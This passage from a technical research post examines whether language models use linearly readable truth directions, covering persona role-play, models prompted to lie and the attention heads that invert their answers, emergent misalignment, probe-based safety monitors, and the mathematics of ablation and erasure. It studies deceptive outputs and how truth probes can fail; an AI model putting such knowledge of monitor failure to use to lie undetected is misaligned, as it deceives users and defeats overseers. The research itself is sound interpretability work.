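| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows use the personas' false beliefs. The third uses other falsehoods, and its probe figure covers only claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, Open Character Training made the model about as stubborn as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe's reading less than half as much. A model's commitment to a false claim can evidently change a good deal without a matching change in the probe's reading.

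The mismatch shows that the truth representation the probe reads doesn't determine the answer by itself, but the answer may still depend on it. A model told to lie also gives answers that contradict its probe readings, and it has to use the truth value to invert it. A model playing Darwin could likewise represent the claim that the aether exists as false, then override that to answer in character.

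At the level of single statements, the two measures are related. The fine-tuned personas stood by about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but a relationship remained when the researchers looked only at how far training had moved each statement's score, which sets aside how plausible the statement was to begin with. The fine-tuned model's average score for the personas' false beliefs was 0.43, but these statements already averaged about 0.38 before training.

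#### Why the two studies disagree about the probe

Ghosh reports that probe readings follow the persona, while Sturgeon and colleagues say prompted role-play leaves the truth representation almost unchanged. The disagreement is partly one of degree, because even in Sturgeon and colleagues' earlier study, prompting lowered the readings less for falsehoods the persona would have believed than for those it would have rejected. This held for all 15 personas, but the effect was small, and the readings for the two kinds of falsehood stayed close together.

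Where the direction is ablated may matter as well. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain text and then applied them to statements in a chat. At layer 56 of Llama-3.3-70B, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it fell to chance. Ablating the probe's direction in a chat at those shallower layers would remove something that no longer tracked truth, and an experimenter could easily mistake the null result for evidence that the model ignores truth.

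Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate what a persona would believe from what it would reject. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. A persona's answers could plausibly come from a signal like this, which would fit Ghosh's account. But the low cosine adds little support. All the statements in that comparison were false today, so truth could not help separate them, and unrelated directions in 8,192 dimensions nearly always have cosines close to zero.

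### Honesty as a default

A model may not need an honesty signal to answer honestly. It can recall a fact without representing any intention to tell the truth. Lying takes extra steps, since the model has to register the instruction to lie and then produce something other than what it recalled. If honesty is the default, deleting a direction associated with honesty will not change honest answers.

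Experiments by Campbell and colleagues on LLaMA-2-70b-chat give this idea some support. The prompts that made the 70B model lie worked poorly on the 7B and 13B versions, as one would expect if lying requires an extra step that smaller models perform badly. One prompt didn't mention lies but told the 70B model to complete its task competently and to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. The model still gave the truthful answer to 81% to 91% of questions about scientific facts. When told simply to answer "in an inaccurate manner", it gave the truthful answer to 5% or fewer.

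Campbell and colleagues also found signs of where the extra step takes place. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on the honestly prompted model also worked on the lying model, some with 90% accuracy. After that layer, accuracy fell as low as 10%, with the probes labelling most true statements false and most false statements true. They suggest that the lying model first works out whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23.

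A small number of attention heads seem to control the reversal. Copying the outputs of every head in those five layers from an honest run had made the lying model much more truthful. The researchers then left out one head at a time, on 50 statements, and found that only 46 heads, 0.9% of those in the model, made a difference. Copying just those 46 raised the lying model's accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 83%, compared with 64% when all the heads in the five layers were copied. With another lying prompt and a different opening for the model's reply, accuracy reached 98%, almost level with the honest model. With the original prompt, it reached only 40% on inventions and 46% on chemical elements, so the heads don't account for every case.

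However, copying also works in the other direction. When the honest model received the same heads' outputs from a lying run, its accuracy on scientific facts fell from 96% to 20%. The heads could carry an instruction to reverse the answer, which is absent by default, or a setting with one value for honesty and another for lying. Copying can't distinguish these, because it always replaces one run's value with the other's. If honesty is the default, deleting the heads' outputs should make the lying model honest and leave the honest model unchanged.

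Even if a model needs no signal to make it honest, it still needs the truth value, or the information to compute it, to say whether "Chicago is in Canada" is true.

Campbell and colleagues ran a stricter test of this need than ablating a single direction. Using a form of LEACE that uses the correct labels, they removed all linearly readable truth information from five layers at a time, at the last 15 tokens. For most sets of layers, this made no noticeable difference to either the honest or the lying model, as expected if the answer rarely depends on that information. But erasing it at layers 19 to 23 or at layers 25 to 29 did affect performance. At those layers the model was probably relying on truth, or on something else that the erasure removed with it. The null results at other layers are hard to interpret, because the method left earlier tokens intact and later layers could have retrieved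 the information from them.

### A necessity check for probes

Researchers who build safety monitors often check only that a direction detects a behaviour and can steer it. A proposal from April 2026 adds a routine third test, which ablates the direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The test was tried on refusal and sycophancy in models from four families.

The check computes the difference of means twice, once in the ordinary way and once after removing the direction along which activations vary most within each class. If the cosine similarity of the two results is at least 0.80, it uses the ordinary one, and otherwise it uses the corrected one. It then ablates the chosen direction at every token. The direction passes if the behaviour changes in the expected way and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Otherwise the check raises an alarm. Of 22 cases,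 17 passed and 5 raised an alarm.

The cases that changed with the correction best show the risk of inferring from a null result that a model doesn't use a direction. In Gemma-2, ablating the ordinary difference of means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. Ablating the corrected version lowered it by 17 points. The ordinary difference of means was contaminated by something else that varied between the classes, which made it look as if refusal didn't depend on the direction.

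An alarm therefore means the chosen direction failed, but provides little evidence about untested directions. The 0.80 threshold also came from the same 22 cases, so its success on them is not an independent test. Truth may also behave differently from refusal or sycophancy.

### What would separate disuse from redundancy

Someone who thinks that truth is spread over several directions can accept every result in Ghosh's post. If the persona acts on the answer through eight equal readings and an ablation removes one, the effect on the model's preference falls by 12.5%, which is close to the top of the range for the truth directions. The number of falsehoods called true could fall by even less. Both accounts predict a small effect from removing one direction.

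The two explanations predict different results as the experimenter removes more. If the model relies on redundant encodings of truth, its answers should get worse and then fail once no new probe can recover truth from anywhere the model could still read it, whereas they should survive even then if the model never used truth to answer. A subspace erasure can therefore decide between the explanations, provided that refitted probes can no longer recover truth afterwards.

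When a model honestly answers plain questions, it says "True" of true statements and "False" of false ones, so its upcoming answer is itself a readable signal of truth. Erasing all such signals at the answer position would erase the answer whichever account is correct. This test therefore needs a task in which the model's answer does not reveal whether the statement is true.

Personas offer a way to test this view. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote statements that are true today and statements that are false today, and in each group a persona would accept some and reject others. With equal numbers of all four kinds, whether a statement is true today does not predict whether the persona will accept it. An experimenter could erase the model's representation of present-day truth and check whether the persona's answers change.

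To test a model speaking in its own voice, one could tell it to use "True" to mean false in half of the prompts. One would first have to confirm that the model follows this instruction, which LLaMA-2-70b-chat mostly did not. If the model still answered both halves correctly after the erasure, its answers would have to come from something other than linearly readable truth, such as a direct comparison between the country it recalls for Chicago and the country named in the sentence.

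## Whether projecting out a direction removes the information

Ablating a direction disables the probe whose weight vector is that direction. Other probes and the model's later layers use other weights, so they may still be able to read truth from what remains. If they can, the model may well keep answering honestly. For a property with two values, such as true and false, whether a deletion leaves a linear probe anything to use depends only on the average activation of each class.

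### The equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved the rule in *LEACE* (2023), and Marks and Tegmark restate half of it in an appendix. If true and false statements have the same average activation, no affine predictor, meaning a score of the form w·h + b, has a lower expected loss than the best constant score. This holds for every convex loss, meaning a loss whose value at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of its values at those scores. The losses used to train logistic probes and support vector machines are convex.

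The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick any w and b, and consider only the true statements. Because the loss is convex, their average loss is at least the loss they would have if each one received their average score.
2. Their average score is w·μ(true) + b, since averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring the average.
3. By the same argument, the false statements have an average loss at least as high as if each one received w·μ(false) + b.
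4. The two means are equal, so these two scores are the same number, c. The predictor therefore does no better than giving every statement the score c, and that is a constant predictor.

For example, if a probe gives two true statements scores of 2 and −2, their logistic losses are 0.13 and 2.13, an average of 1.13. Giving both statements the average score of 0 lowers the average loss to 0.69.

The converse also holds for logistic loss, so if the class means differ, some probe has a lower loss than every constant probe. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the best constant probe assigns a probability of one half to everything. Changing its weight vector from zero to εd, for a small ε > 0, lowers the loss by about ε|d|²/4, which is positive because the means differ.

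### Which direction to delete

Let r be a vector of length 1. Ablating r changes the gap between the class means from d to

d − (d·r)r

If r points along d, projecting it out leaves no gap between the class means, and the theorem applies. If r is at an angle φ to d, a gap of length |d| sin φ remains, and a new probe can use it. The difference of means is therefore the only single direction whose projection removes everything a logistic probe could learn, as Marks and Tegmark note. Projecting out a probe's direction generally doesn't achieve this, because that direction points along Σ⁻¹d rather than d.

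Deleting the direction that best classifies statements as true or false does not necessarily remove all the information about truth. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, d was (1, 0), and the best classifier pointed along (1, −0.9) and was right 87% of the time. Deleting the classifier's direction leaves all the activations on a line along (0.9, 1). The class means are still 0.67 apart on this line, where the standard deviation is 1.38, so a refitted probe is about 60% accurate. Deleting d instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution for true and false statements, so a refitted probe is at chance.

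Projecting out a direction can leave much more of the information in place. The probe trained on standardised features in the earlier example classified 76% of statements correctly and pointed almost entirely along a coordinate with very little variance. Deleting its direction would lower the accuracy of a refitted probe only to 69%. The choice of direction may therefore be enough to explain a null result from ablating a probe direction.

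### The smallest edit that works

Directional ablation is one of many ways to equalise the means. An affine map h → Ph + b does so whenever P sends d to zero, and setting every activation to zero would also qualify, though it would wreck the model. Belrose and colleagues looked for the map that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. For two classes it is

h′ = h − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

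where μ is the average of all the activations. This is the two-class case of LEACE. Σ can be the covariance within each class or the covariance of all the activations together, because both give the same fraction.

The fraction contains the best classifier, Σ⁻¹d, which is the filter described earlier. LEACE uses this filter to estimate how far an activation is from the overall mean in the direction of "true", then moves the activation back by that amount along the pattern, d.

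In the correlated example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best prediction of it from the second. The mean squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to its mean. A logistic probe can learn nothing from either version, but LEACE keeps the variation that the two coordinates share.

The difference matters in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased the part of speech of each word (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models, and measured how well the models still predicted text. They compared LEACE with an orthogonal method called spectral attribute removal, which for two classes is the same as deleting the difference of means. The figures are prediction losses in bits per byte, so lower is better:

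| Model | No change | Random directions deleted | LEACE | Orthogonal deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

After the orthogonal deletion, the LLaMA models did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.90. The two methods remove the same linearly readable information, so the extra damage comes from whatever else the orthogonal deletion disturbs. An experimenter who used only orthogonal deletion would overestimate how much the models rely on parts of speech.

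This bias has the opposite effect for a null result. Ordinary directional ablation changes more than it needs to, so if it removes the right direction d and the answers still don't change, a weak edit can't explain the null result.

### Exact copies do not survive

Projecting out the difference-of-means direction removes every exact copy of a signal held in the same vector, whether there are two copies or 50. Suppose the activation is h = (y, y), where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Deleting only the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The difference of means points along (1, 1), so projecting it out subtracts (y, y) and leaves (0, 0).

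If one copy is noisier than the other, a trained probe gives it less weight. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, the best classifier weights them 25 to 1. Deleting that classifier's direction leaves the second copy almost untouched, and a refitted probe is about 97% accurate. Deleting (1, 1) leaves only the difference between the two noise terms, which contains no information about truth.

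#### Twenty good probes and one direction

A 2023 experiment on two older models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, found this contrast. The experimenter used contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels from pairs of statements with opposite truth values, and trained 20 probes in turn, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. With all the datasets combined, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes. For UnifiedQA, deleting the first probe's direction lowered the accuracy of the next one from 92% to 91%. But when the experimenter deleted the difference of means, the accuracy of both these probes and supervised ones fell to about 50%.

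The experimenter concluded that one direction held all the linearly available information about truth, and that intrinsic redundancy in the data did not explain the 20 good probes. A commenter objected that the drop to 50% may be a fact about linear algebra more than about language models. They generated artificial data with two separate coordinates that each predicted the label, projected out the difference-of-means direction, and found that no linear classifier did well on the result. Another commenter pointed out that a vector whose coordinates are all noisy copies of one number is clearly redundant, even though a single direction contains all the information about that number.

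The experimenter agreed that the argument wasn't specific to neural networks, but said the result isn't guaranteed for all data. A few outliers can pull a class's mean away from most of its points, so a classifier may still do better than 50% after the means are made equal.

Both sides have a point, because the theorem is about loss and not accuracy. Suppose that one coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the truth 90% of the time, while a second agrees 70% of the time, independently. The difference of means points along (2, 1). After its deletion, the only thing left is the first coordinate minus twice the second, which takes these values:

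| Remaining reading | Share of true statements | Share of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7% | 27% |
| −1 | 63% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 63% |
| 3 | 27% | 7% |

Both columns average zero, so logistic regression gives every statement the same score. But a rule that calls a statement true when the reading is below zero would be right 70% of the time, and a rule based on all four values would be right 90% of the time. Real activations are much smoother than this, so recovering truth this accurately is unlikely. Still, a failed logistic probe doesn't quite prove that no threshold could work.

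The first commenter was right on the main question. For any property with two values, in any data, deleting the exact difference of means leaves a logistic probe nothing it can use to predict the property. The result would be the same whether the model had one truth signal, two separate ones, or 20 copies, so it isn't evidence that truth has a single direction. The 20 good probes aren't evidence that truth has several directions either, because noisy copies of one signal would also produce them.

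### One projection or many

Before the equal-means result was widely known, researchers usually erased a property by iterative nullspace projection, which Ying and colleagues used to remove truth directions one after another. The method, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), repeats the deletion because a new classifier can often still predict the property better than chance after the first deletion. For a two-valued property, each round deletes one more dimension.

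Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared this iterative method with deleting the difference-of-means direction once. They tried to remove gender from the word embeddings (fixed vectors for single words) of 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 with women. A single deletion reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while the iterative method needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. They explain that the iterative method used a support vector machine, which sets its direction by the outermost points of each class and largely ignores the rest.

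The extra rounds also changed things unrelated to gender. For 40 randomly chosen words, one deletion changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while the full iterative procedure changed 43. The full procedure also improved the correlation between the embeddings and human judgments of word similarity from 0.37 to 0.49. But a single mean deletion followed by 34 random ones gave an average of 0.48, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions, not from losing gender information.

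This collateral damage can change the conclusion of an experiment. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of the iterative method deleted 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. The layer where erasure most affected the model's predictions was layer 6 with the iterative method and layer 11 with LEACE. Similarly, if an experimenter deletes 20 probe directions for truth and the model's honesty then fails, the result shows little without a matched control that deletes 20 random directions.

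Haghighatkhah and colleagues also offer a version that resists outliers by replacing each class mean with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that every plane through it has many data points on both sides. They prove that after projecting out the direction between the two medians, every linear classifier makes some errors. But the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With 7,500 points per class in 300 dimensions, the guaranteed minimum is only 25 errors. The Tukey median is also slow to compute, and they recommend the ordinary mean in practice.

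### What survives when statements differ in kind

The theorem covers all the statements together, and truth may still be readable within each kind. Negation gives the clearest example. In the two-dimensional model of Bürger and co-authors, truth shifts affirmative statements along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. With t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), the activations relative to their mean are as follows:

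| Statement | Before ablation | After deleting (1, 1) | After deleting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Negated, true | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The difference of means computed from affirmative statements is a multiple of (1, 1). Projecting out this direction removes all the truth information from those statements but none from the negated ones, which remain at +√2 and −√2 along the direction (1, −1)/√2.

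The difference of means over affirmative and negated statements together is a multiple of (1, 0), so deleting that direction leaves the second coordinate intact. A probe refitted to the pooled data is then at chance, but any computation that also uses whether the sentence contains "not" can recover the answer by reversing the sign of the second coordinate for negated statements.

A later layer could do this easily. Let p be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements, and let x be the second coordinate. Then

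|x + p| − 1

is +1 for all true statements and −1 for all false ones. Besides attention heads, most transformer layers have a feed-forward part that applies a simple nonlinear function to weighted sums of its inputs. Two such units can compute an absolute value, provided that the model also represents p, and it could hardly process negation without doing so.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same pattern in medical images. They used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube from the vectors that image models produce for chest X-rays, while trying to preserve whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Afterwards, a linear attack on the whole dataset did worse at detecting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube. The leak also persisted in all four image models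 they tested on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

Their remedy is to equalise the means within each group. For truth and negation, this means deleting both (1, 1) and (1, −1). This can make truth unreadable without also removing negation only if the two are unrelated in the data. If 80% of the affirmative statements are true and 80% of the negated ones are false, a probe that detects only negation classifies truth correctly 80% of the time. He et al. prove that when two properties are related in this way, no erasure can make the first unreadable both overall and within each group unless it also removes all linear information about the second. An experimenter who erased truth overall from such a dataset would therefore damage the model's representation of "not" and might mistake the resulting errors for a loss of truth. A dataset with the same proportion of true statements in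 both groups avoids this conflict.

Statements differ in more ways than negation. If the truth direction for a new kind of statement has a cosine of 0.8 with the deleted direction, the projection leaves 60% of the distance between the means of its true and false statements. Haghighatkhah and colleagues list unrepresentative labelled data as a weakness of every projection method for this reason. So a refit check on pooled data should come with separate checks on each kind of statement in the behavioural test.

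### The estimated direction is never exact

The theorem requires equal means, and an experimenter can equalise only the means of the statements at hand. The deleted vector is an estimate of d, so some of the true gap remains. Its size follows from the earlier example of a residual stream with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and a true d of length 4. Before the ablation, the best probe is 98% accurate. The last column gives the accuracy of the best possible probe afterwards:

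| Statements per class used to estimate d | Cosine between the estimate and d | Best probe on new statements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 59% |

Truth remains fairly easy to read after deleting an estimated direction that has a cosine of 0.94 with the true one. With 8,192 coordinates instead of 1,024, estimating the direction equally well would take eight times as many statements. These figures describe a probe with unlimited training data, and a real one would recover less. Even so, an ablation based on a few hundred statements may leave truth readable.

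The usual check can miss this entirely. After deleting d, the class means are exactly equal on the statements used to estimate it, so a logistic probe refitted to those statements must give a constant score. This outcome holds by construction, as He and colleagues point out, and is not evidence about new data. A meaningful check trains the new probe on fresh statements and tests it on another fresh set.

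### Encodings that no linear probe can read

When two classes have equal means, a logistic probe cannot tell them apart, but other kinds of probe may still be able to. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted the difference of means from their word embeddings, a small neural network with one hidden layer still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy. Such a network reached 85.0% after 35 rounds of the iterative method, so deleting more directions did not solve the problem.

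If the activations of both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, projecting out the difference-of-means direction makes the two distributions identical, because their means are then equal too. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then distinguish them. A nonlinear probe can still recover the label only if this assumption fails, for example if activations vary more for false statements than for true ones.

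The artificial one-layer transformer described earlier is an extreme example of information that a linear probe can miss, because only the length of its activations distinguishes true from false until the normalisation step makes truth linearly readable. An erasure just before that step could fail even if it passed every linear test at that site. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by erasing immediately after normalisation. But the feed-forward part of the next layer is also nonlinear, so a model may still use information that no linear probe can find.

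### The value left in place of the reading

Two ablations can remove the same information and still affect the model differently, because they pass different values to later layers. Ordinary directional ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which, as already mentioned, risks pushing every statement towards "true" or "false". LEACE sets the component to its average instead.

Suppose the reading along d averages −1 for true statements and −5 for false ones, and a later layer classifies anything above −3 as true. Setting the reading to zero puts every statement above that threshold, and further above it than the average true statement was before. The model then classifies false statements as true, along with the true ones. An experimenter who tests only true statements sees no effect, even though the model depends completely on the direction.

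Testing the model on ordinary questions can be similarly misleading. Suppose a later layer corrects a draft answer whenever the reading falls below −3. On easy questions, the draft is right and the layer makes no correction. Fixing the reading at zero also prevents any correction, so the answers stay the same. The direction would affect the answer only on questions where the draft was wrong.

If the readings averaged 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, with a threshold of 4, zero would lie on the "false" side instead, and the same ablation would make the model reject every statement. Nothing in training puts the boundary between true and false at zero, so the experimenter has to measure it. Setting the removed component to zero instead of its average may also explain part of the damage from orthogonal deletion in the part-of-speech experiment. Orthogonal deletion also lacks LEACE's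 adjustment for correlated coordinates.

Using the average is safer, but it can still favor one answer if the mix of statements is unbalanced. If 90% of the statements are true, the average reading in the first example is −1.4, which is on the "true" side of the −3 threshold. The midpoint between the two class means doesn't depend on the mix, and in this example it falls exactly on the threshold. Whichever value the experimenter chooses, reporting results separately for true and false statements would show whether the model has started giving the same answer to everything.

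### Erasure at one place

These results all concern one set of activations. Even if experimenters delete the exact d, check every kind of statement and rule out nonlinear readers, the theorem applies only to the layer and token positions where they deleted it.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, measured how quickly erased information can return. Their transformer estimates how far away galaxies are from their brightness and images, and it also represents how spread out a galaxy looks. Before erasure, a linear probe on the first layer's output, averaged over tokens, explained 90% of the variation in this property. LEACE reduced that to zero. Immediately after the second layer's attention step, a new probe explained 91%, almost the same as in the untouched model.

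After the erasure, a probe for distance at the end of the network still explained 5.4 percentage points less of the variation than before, compared with a loss of 1.1 points after a control erasure with shuffled labels. The recovered information did not fully replace what had been erased. The test for erasure used an average over tokens, so individual tokens may have kept some information that cancelled out in the average. Because attention weights tokens unequally, it could have picked up that information.

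## Whether later layers and other tokens supply what was removed

After an erasure at one layer and token, later layers can still use vectors that the edit did not change. The model may therefore still answer honestly because it gets the truth value from elsewhere.

### One question traced through the network

Suppose a 40-layer model processes the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" roughly as follows. In the early layers, the vector at "Chicago" comes to represent that the city is in the United States. Attention carries this to "Canada", where the model compares the two countries. By layer 15, the vectors at "Canada" and at the full stop both separate true statements from false ones, consistent with where Marks and Tegmark located truth in LLaMA-2-13B. In later layers, attention heads at the final colon read the truth value and raise the score for "false". The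 experimenter ablates the truth direction r at the full stop, just after layer 15.

The heads at the colon can still read the truth value from "Canada". Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so editing the full stop changes nothing at "Canada" in any layer. The edit also leaves in place anything that later tokens copied from the full stop before layer 15.

Later layers can also compute the truth value again. If an experimenter deletes all truth information from every token after layer 15, the vector at "Chicago" still represents the United States, and the vector at "Canada" still represents Canada. A truth probe would find nothing because neither country is a truth value, but layer 20 could recover the truth value by comparing the two countries.

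Later components can also write along r again. Suppose this false statement has a reading of −3 along r at the full stop, and the ablation sets it to 0. If layer 16 then adds −1 along r and layer 17 adds −1.5, the reading would be −2.5, compared with −5.5 in an ordinary run. A later component that responds only to the sign would behave as before. The additions must come from somewhere, such as another token, a new comparison of the countries, or a second truth direction in the same vector.

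There is evidence that models can use these routes, though it does not involve truth directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any thought it detected. They added a direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations for the user's message only. In most trials, the model named the word only at the point in its reply where it reported the thought. Information at earlier tokens can evidently have almost no effect on the output until the model reaches a later token where it is relevant.

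Later layers recover more of the erased information when the erasure happens early. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one layer of a language model and trained new probes on all the layers after it. When the model could see the word itself, the new probes were 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual after removal from one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate after removal from a deeper layer. The model can probably work out a word's part of speech from its identity, but a late erasure leaves few layers in which to do so.

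### One layer or all of them, one token or all of them

An experimenter can close some of these routes by ablating r in more places:

| Where r is ablated | What can still supply the truth value | Collateral damage to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | Other tokens, later layers, other directions | Little |
| Final token, every layer | Earlier tokens, through heads that write in another direction | Loss of the ability to state the answer |
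| Every token, one layer | A fresh comparison in a later layer, other directions | Some, at tokens where r has another role |
| Every token, every layer | Other directions, nonlinear encodings | Potentially a lot |

Ablating r only at the final token may not remove the truth value, because attention heads apply a matrix to what they read from earlier tokens. A truth value that lies along r at the full stop can therefore arrive at the colon along a different direction, and projecting r out at the colon in all 40 layers would not remove it. In the last few layers, r may also overlap with the direction that separates the output words "true" and "false". Ablating r there could damage the answer even if the model never used r to judge the statement.

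If the experimenter projects r out only between layers, the model can still use r within a layer. Each layer usually runs its attention heads first and its feed-forward part second, so the heads can add a component along r that the feed-forward part uses before the next projection. Projecting r out after each step prevents this.

It is also unclear which direction to use at each layer. Researchers commonly take the direction from one layer and ablate it at all of them, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* does across 80 layers so that later layers cannot restore it. This is risky for truth because Poulis and colleagues found differences between early and middle layers. A direction from layer 15 may be unrelated to truth at layer 5, and deleting it there would then do damage without removing any information about truth. Fitting a separate direction at each layer is better, but the experimenter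 has to fit them in order, with the earlier ablations in place. Those ablations change the class means at every later layer, so directions fitted to ordinary runs would no longer be exact.

Broad ablations also disturb more of the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting a random direction at all 80 layers changed the text of 42 of 50 completions. So a broad ablation is more informative than a narrow one if the model's answers stay the same, but if they get worse, the cause is harder to identify.

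### Self-repair

Sometimes the output of a later component changes in a way that offsets the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Certain attention heads copied the name to the output. When the researchers ablated those heads, other heads in later layers, which they called backup heads, copied the name instead.

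McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when one whole attention layer was removed while a model recalled facts, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the effect by training the network to cope with losses. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever word currently scores highest.

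To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start with a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output adds to the score of the correct next word. Then

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text, and repeated the test on other models. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

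Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablation usually shortens the vector, so what remains is divided by a smaller number. If the vector is (6, 8) and the first coordinate favours the right word, dividing by the length, 10, makes that coordinate 0.6. Removing a component that contributed (3, 0) leaves (3, 8), and dividing by the new length makes the first coordinate 0.35, instead of the 0.30 it would be with the old length. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Normalisation can hide a loss of confidence, but it can't keep answers correct by itself, because it scales the scores for "true" and "false" by the same factor.

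Another source is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and, in response, a later neuron subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. For one head in Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

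Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but later suspected that many cases are side effects of putting the model into a state that no real input would produce. They recommend ablations that keep activations closer to ordinary ones. Zeroing an output is the worst of the common choices because it changes the vector's length the most.

Later layers also oppose earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition grew almost linearly as the researchers scaled up the earlier layer's output. When they removed that output, the next layer's output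 could instead point in the same direction as what was removed.

They also estimated how a layer responds to a small change along each direction. Among the directions most prominent in the previous layer's output, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. If a truth direction had a response of −1, the next layer would add back the 3 that an ablation subtracted, and the ablation would seem to have no effect on the direction. But the reading after that layer would be the same whatever the reading before it, so the direction would not have carried truth past that layer even without the ablation. With a response of 0.5, a loss of 3 would grow to 4.5. Patrawala and colleagues did not test truth directions, so it is unknown which case applies to them.

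### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair is mostly this kind of standing opposition. They tested the idea on judgements of truth in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took true statements from a collection of about 1,200 facts and made a false partner for each by swapping in another answer of the same type. They kept only the pairs in which the model correctly judged both statements as true or false, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

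In each model, they identified one or two neurons that supply much of the verdict, which they call the core. They then gave the core the value that it takes on the statement's partner, so that it pushed towards the wrong answer. The margin below is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, added up over the two statements in a pair:

| Model | Neurons in the core | Ordinary margin | Margin after the swap | Share lost |
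|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

A swap is a harsher intervention than a deletion, but the right answer still scored higher than the wrong one on average, so counting answers alone would have missed most of the effect. The model's answer flipped only when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core well beyond its value for the opposite statement.

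They describe every such intervention as a dose, λ. If v is the value that the experimenter gives a core neuron, m is the midpoint between its ordinary values on the two partners, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on this one, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 fully swaps its values between a true statement and its false partner. Suppose the neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −1.5 for the true statement and +1.5 for the false one, which pushes both towards "false". Zeroing a reading in directional ablation carries the same risk.

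The researchers next examined later components that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They chose these from the model's weights, before running any interventions. They measured each component's contribution by giving it the value it takes on the partner statement and recording how much the margin fell. For most components, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

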